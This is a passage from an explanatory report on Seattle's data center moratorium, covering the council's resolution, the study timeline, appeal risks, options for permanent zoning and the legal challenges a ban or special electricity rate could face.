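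The order of the tasks creates two problems. The framework is due after the zoning draft, although the city may want to write parts of it into the zoning rules. The economic analysis is the study most relevant to a ban, because the Seattle Mayor's Office wanted it to consider where data centers would go instead, but it has no deadline, so the council could vote in March before it is finished.

### What Resolution 32204 adds

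The council passed Resolution 32204 on the same day as the moratorium. A resolution records what the council wants and can't stop a developer from building anything. Its full title, given in tldrgov's *Parks and City Light Committee* (2026), names six areas of concern, and the work plan deals with some of them better than others:

- **Grid capacity and reliability:** No department has a separate deadline for this. City Light's rule that data centers must wait for power covers part of it.
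- **Water usage:** This is the job of Seattle Public Utilities.
- **Utility rates:** The council has dealt with electricity but not, as far as is known, with water.
- **Land use and development:** The construction department's draft is due in January.
- **Jobs and the economy:** The undated economic analysis would cover these.
- **Public health:** The benefits framework is supposed to consider pollution standards, but the work plan doesn't call for a health study of its own.

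The resolution also asks the mayor's departments to help develop policies and legislation. According to Sundberg, the council said in the proposed version that it intended to create a separate rate class for large data centers. It created one in July.

The April draft was broader than the moratorium. According to the Seattle City Council, it defined data centers by their buildings and equipment, with no minimum size, and also requested reports on environmental sustainability and community well-being. If the final version kept that definition, the studies could cover the small data centers that the freeze does not restrict.

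### What could make the permanent rules late

If the council votes by the end of March, it will have about ten weeks left before the freeze expires. Permanent zoning rules, unlike the emergency moratorium, normally need environmental review, and opponents have been able to challenge the result before the city's hearing examiner. Such an appeal could easily use up those ten weeks.

A council staff member told the land use committee in May that there had been about 25 such appeals in ten years, according to the automated transcript on tldrgov. The examiner dismissed most of the weak ones within one to four months. When the examiner held a full hearing and upheld the city's review, the appeal took an average of 285 days. An appeal filed in mid-January 2027 could therefore last until late October, more than four months after the freeze is due to end.

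A data center company might appeal to delay strict rules, and a neighborhood group might appeal because it thinks the city underestimated the pollution. In May, the committee was considering Council Bill 121215, which would abolish these appeals for zoning rules, though people could still go to a state hearings board or the courts. It is unclear whether the council passed the bill. If it didn't, the council is more likely to extend the freeze, whatever it thinks of data centers.

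### The permanent choices

Permanent rules could take several forms, and the council could combine some of them.

| Option | July requests it would meet | How the city could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in all zones | A complete ban, if it covers every size | Refuse permits |
| Size cap | Keeping the restrictions | Check electrical capacity before and after construction |
| Spacing rules | Protection from clusters, in part | Measure distances when a developer applies |
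| Conditions on noise, backup power and disclosure | Protection from pollution, in part | Inspect, fine and suspend permits |
| Negotiated benefits | A voice for residents, if they take part | Sue over a broken contract |
| Price alone | Paying for grid improvements | Withhold electric service |

A ban is the simplest option to enforce, but under the code's current definition, a ban on "data centers" would still allow a 19 MVA one. To satisfy the July speaker who wanted them banned entirely, the council would have to remove the minimum size from the definition. A ban that broad would also block new buildings for the shared services that hospitals and 911 centers use. Existing data centers could normally stay open, but they might not be able to expand.

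The council has shown little interest in a full ban. Lin, who chairs the land use committee, said in April that the city should "prohibit mega data centers unless" they could be sustainable and benefit everyone, which is closer to a strict permit system than a ban. An ordinary zoning ordinance needs five votes, and Juarez is the only member known to have spoken in favor of stopping data centers entirely.

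A permanent size cap could keep the current threshold or lower it. The council would want to fix the moratorium's gaps by counting neighboring buildings with the same owner as one facility and limiting each site's total growth. City Light's meters would show whether an owner was exceeding the cap.

A limit on the whole city's capacity would better serve the speaker who wanted residents to help decide how much to build. If the council held neighborhood meetings and settled on 100 MVA of new capacity, for example, that would be enough for five data centers of 20 MVA or ten of 10 MVA. Deciding which projects get the capacity would be harder. First come, first served would be easy to run, while scoring projects on their benefits would give the public more influence but developers more to dispute. The work plan doesn't include a study of such a limit. Sundberg reported that Jones, of 350 Seattle,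 had already complained in May that the council needed a better plan for using the feedback it collected.

Rules requiring space between data centers could backfire. Seattle's existing data centers are all downtown, so a rule that included them might close downtown to new ones and push developers toward SoDo and the Duwamish, close to the neighborhoods several speakers were trying to protect. If the rule excluded them, the downtown cluster could keep growing. The council could avoid both results by measuring distance from homes as well as from other data centers.

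Conditions would work best through a conditional use permit, which a developer gets only by showing that a project meets certain standards. Anchorage uses this approach, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Seattle could set noise and diesel limits in the permit, then fine an operator who broke them or suspend the permit. Disclosure would help inspectors and neighbors check compliance. The Water Foundation recommends that companies report both projected and actual water use, including peak demand.

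Meeting the speaker's demand for new renewable power would require a further condition. City Light could add it to its service agreements, which would also apply in the utility's territory outside Seattle. Zoning is less suited to this because building inspectors don't handle electricity purchases.

Negotiated benefits depend on the contract's terms. Sundberg warned that companies' promises need to be specific and enforceable, and Jones called voluntary agreements "part of the national data center playbook." A promise to pay a stated sum by a stated date would be much easier to enforce in court than a promise to "support local housing," which would be almost impossible to enforce. Neighborhood groups could also sign the agreement so they wouldn't have to rely on the city to enforce it.

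The city can't make everything on the wish list a permit requirement. Washington law generally prevents cities from charging a developer for more than the project makes reasonably necessary. The US Supreme Court similarly requires a city's demands to be connected to a project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A requirement for quieter fans would easily meet both tests. A daycare center would be harder to justify for a building with perhaps 25 employees, though a company could voluntarily agree to pay for one.

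Some critics of data centers support relying on price alone. One person told the committee in May that limiting them was easy: "All you have to do is charge for electricity correctly." Seattle City Light's July policy already does much of this. But a company that can afford the price can still build next to someone's bedroom. Pricing also doesn't address the objection of people who think Seattle should use its limited power for something else, however much a data center pays.

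The most practical combination is probably a size cap, conditions for data centers below the cap, and City Light's prices. It would meet more of the July requests than any single option except a complete ban, and would allow the services that the council wants to keep.

### Would a ban survive in court?

Washington's constitution lets cities make local rules that don't conflict with state law, including rules about which uses are allowed in each zone. Cities less often exclude a use from every zone, but in 2015 the state supreme court upheld a citywide ban on medical marijuana gardens in Kent, a city south of Seattle. That ruling is an imperfect precedent for a data center ban because the court relied on a state law that specifically let cities regulate those gardens.

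The Growth Management Act is a possible obstacle to a ban because it requires zoning rules to be consistent with a city's comprehensive plan, its long-term guide to growth. The council might have to amend the plan if a ban contradicted the plan's goals for industry or jobs. The act also forbids cities to exclude "essential public facilities" such as airports and prisons. A private data center is unlikely to qualify, although a company might argue that one handling emergency calls does.

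State lawmakers can take this kind of power away from cities. They have already done so for some moratoriums on emergency shelters and supportive housing, as FindLaw's *Washington Revised Code Title 36. Counties § 36.70A.390. Moratoria, interim zoning controls* shows. That version, current as of January 2025, has no exception for data centers. The legislature could add one in 2027 if it wanted uniform statewide rules.

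Property rights are a weaker objection. The US Constitution requires a government to compensate owners when it takes private property, and regulation can count as a taking if it goes far enough. The clearest case is a rule that leaves land with no economic use. A ban would rarely do that, since an owner in SoDo who couldn't build a data center could still build a warehouse or rent to a manufacturer. Courts would otherwise weigh how much money the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected and what kind of rule the city had adopted. Someone who paid a high price for land before April 2026, expecting to build a data center, would have a better claim than someone who bought it during the freeze.

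Courts give temporary freezes even more leeway. In 2002, the Supreme Court ruled on moratoriums that had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months. According to excerpts in *Chapter 23 Land Use Moratoria*, the court considered moratoriums a widely used planning tool. It suggested that any lasting more than a year might deserve "special skepticism," but it refused to treat every such delay as unconstitutional. Seattle's freeze would pass 32 months in February 2029, during a fourth extension. A shorter freeze wouldn't necessarily be safe in court, because the Tahoe planners had needed the time to write a complicated regional plan. If Seattle finished its studies in 2027 and kept renewing the freeze, a judge might reasonably question the need for more delay.

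An electric utility with a monopoly traditionally has a duty to serve everyone in its territory who accepts reasonable terms. A zoning ban mostly avoids this issue, since a building that can't get a permit doesn't need power. But if Tukwila allowed a data center and City Light flatly refused to connect it, the developer would have a stronger case. City Light's policy of offering service once the power and equipment are available is easier to defend.

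The higher price could also be challenged in court, as Sundberg suggested before the council adopted it. A developer could point out that a new 15 MVA hospital would pay ordinary prices while a 15 MVA data center would pay more, even if City Light had to buy expensive power for both. The city could answer that data centers might arrive faster and in greater numbers than any other large customer. Cryptocurrency miners made a similar complaint about a special price class in Grant County and lost in federal court in 2020. That ruling helps Seattle, although the two policies differ.

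It is unclear whether anyone has sued over Seattle's moratorium, or whether a court elsewhere has ruled on a data center moratorium. A challenge to permanent zoning rules would probably start at the Growth Management Hearings Board, a state panel that presumes such rules are valid unless a challenger proves otherwise. Developers who still want to build in Seattle may decide it is cheaper to wait for the March vote than to sue over a freeze that could expire before a judge hears the case.
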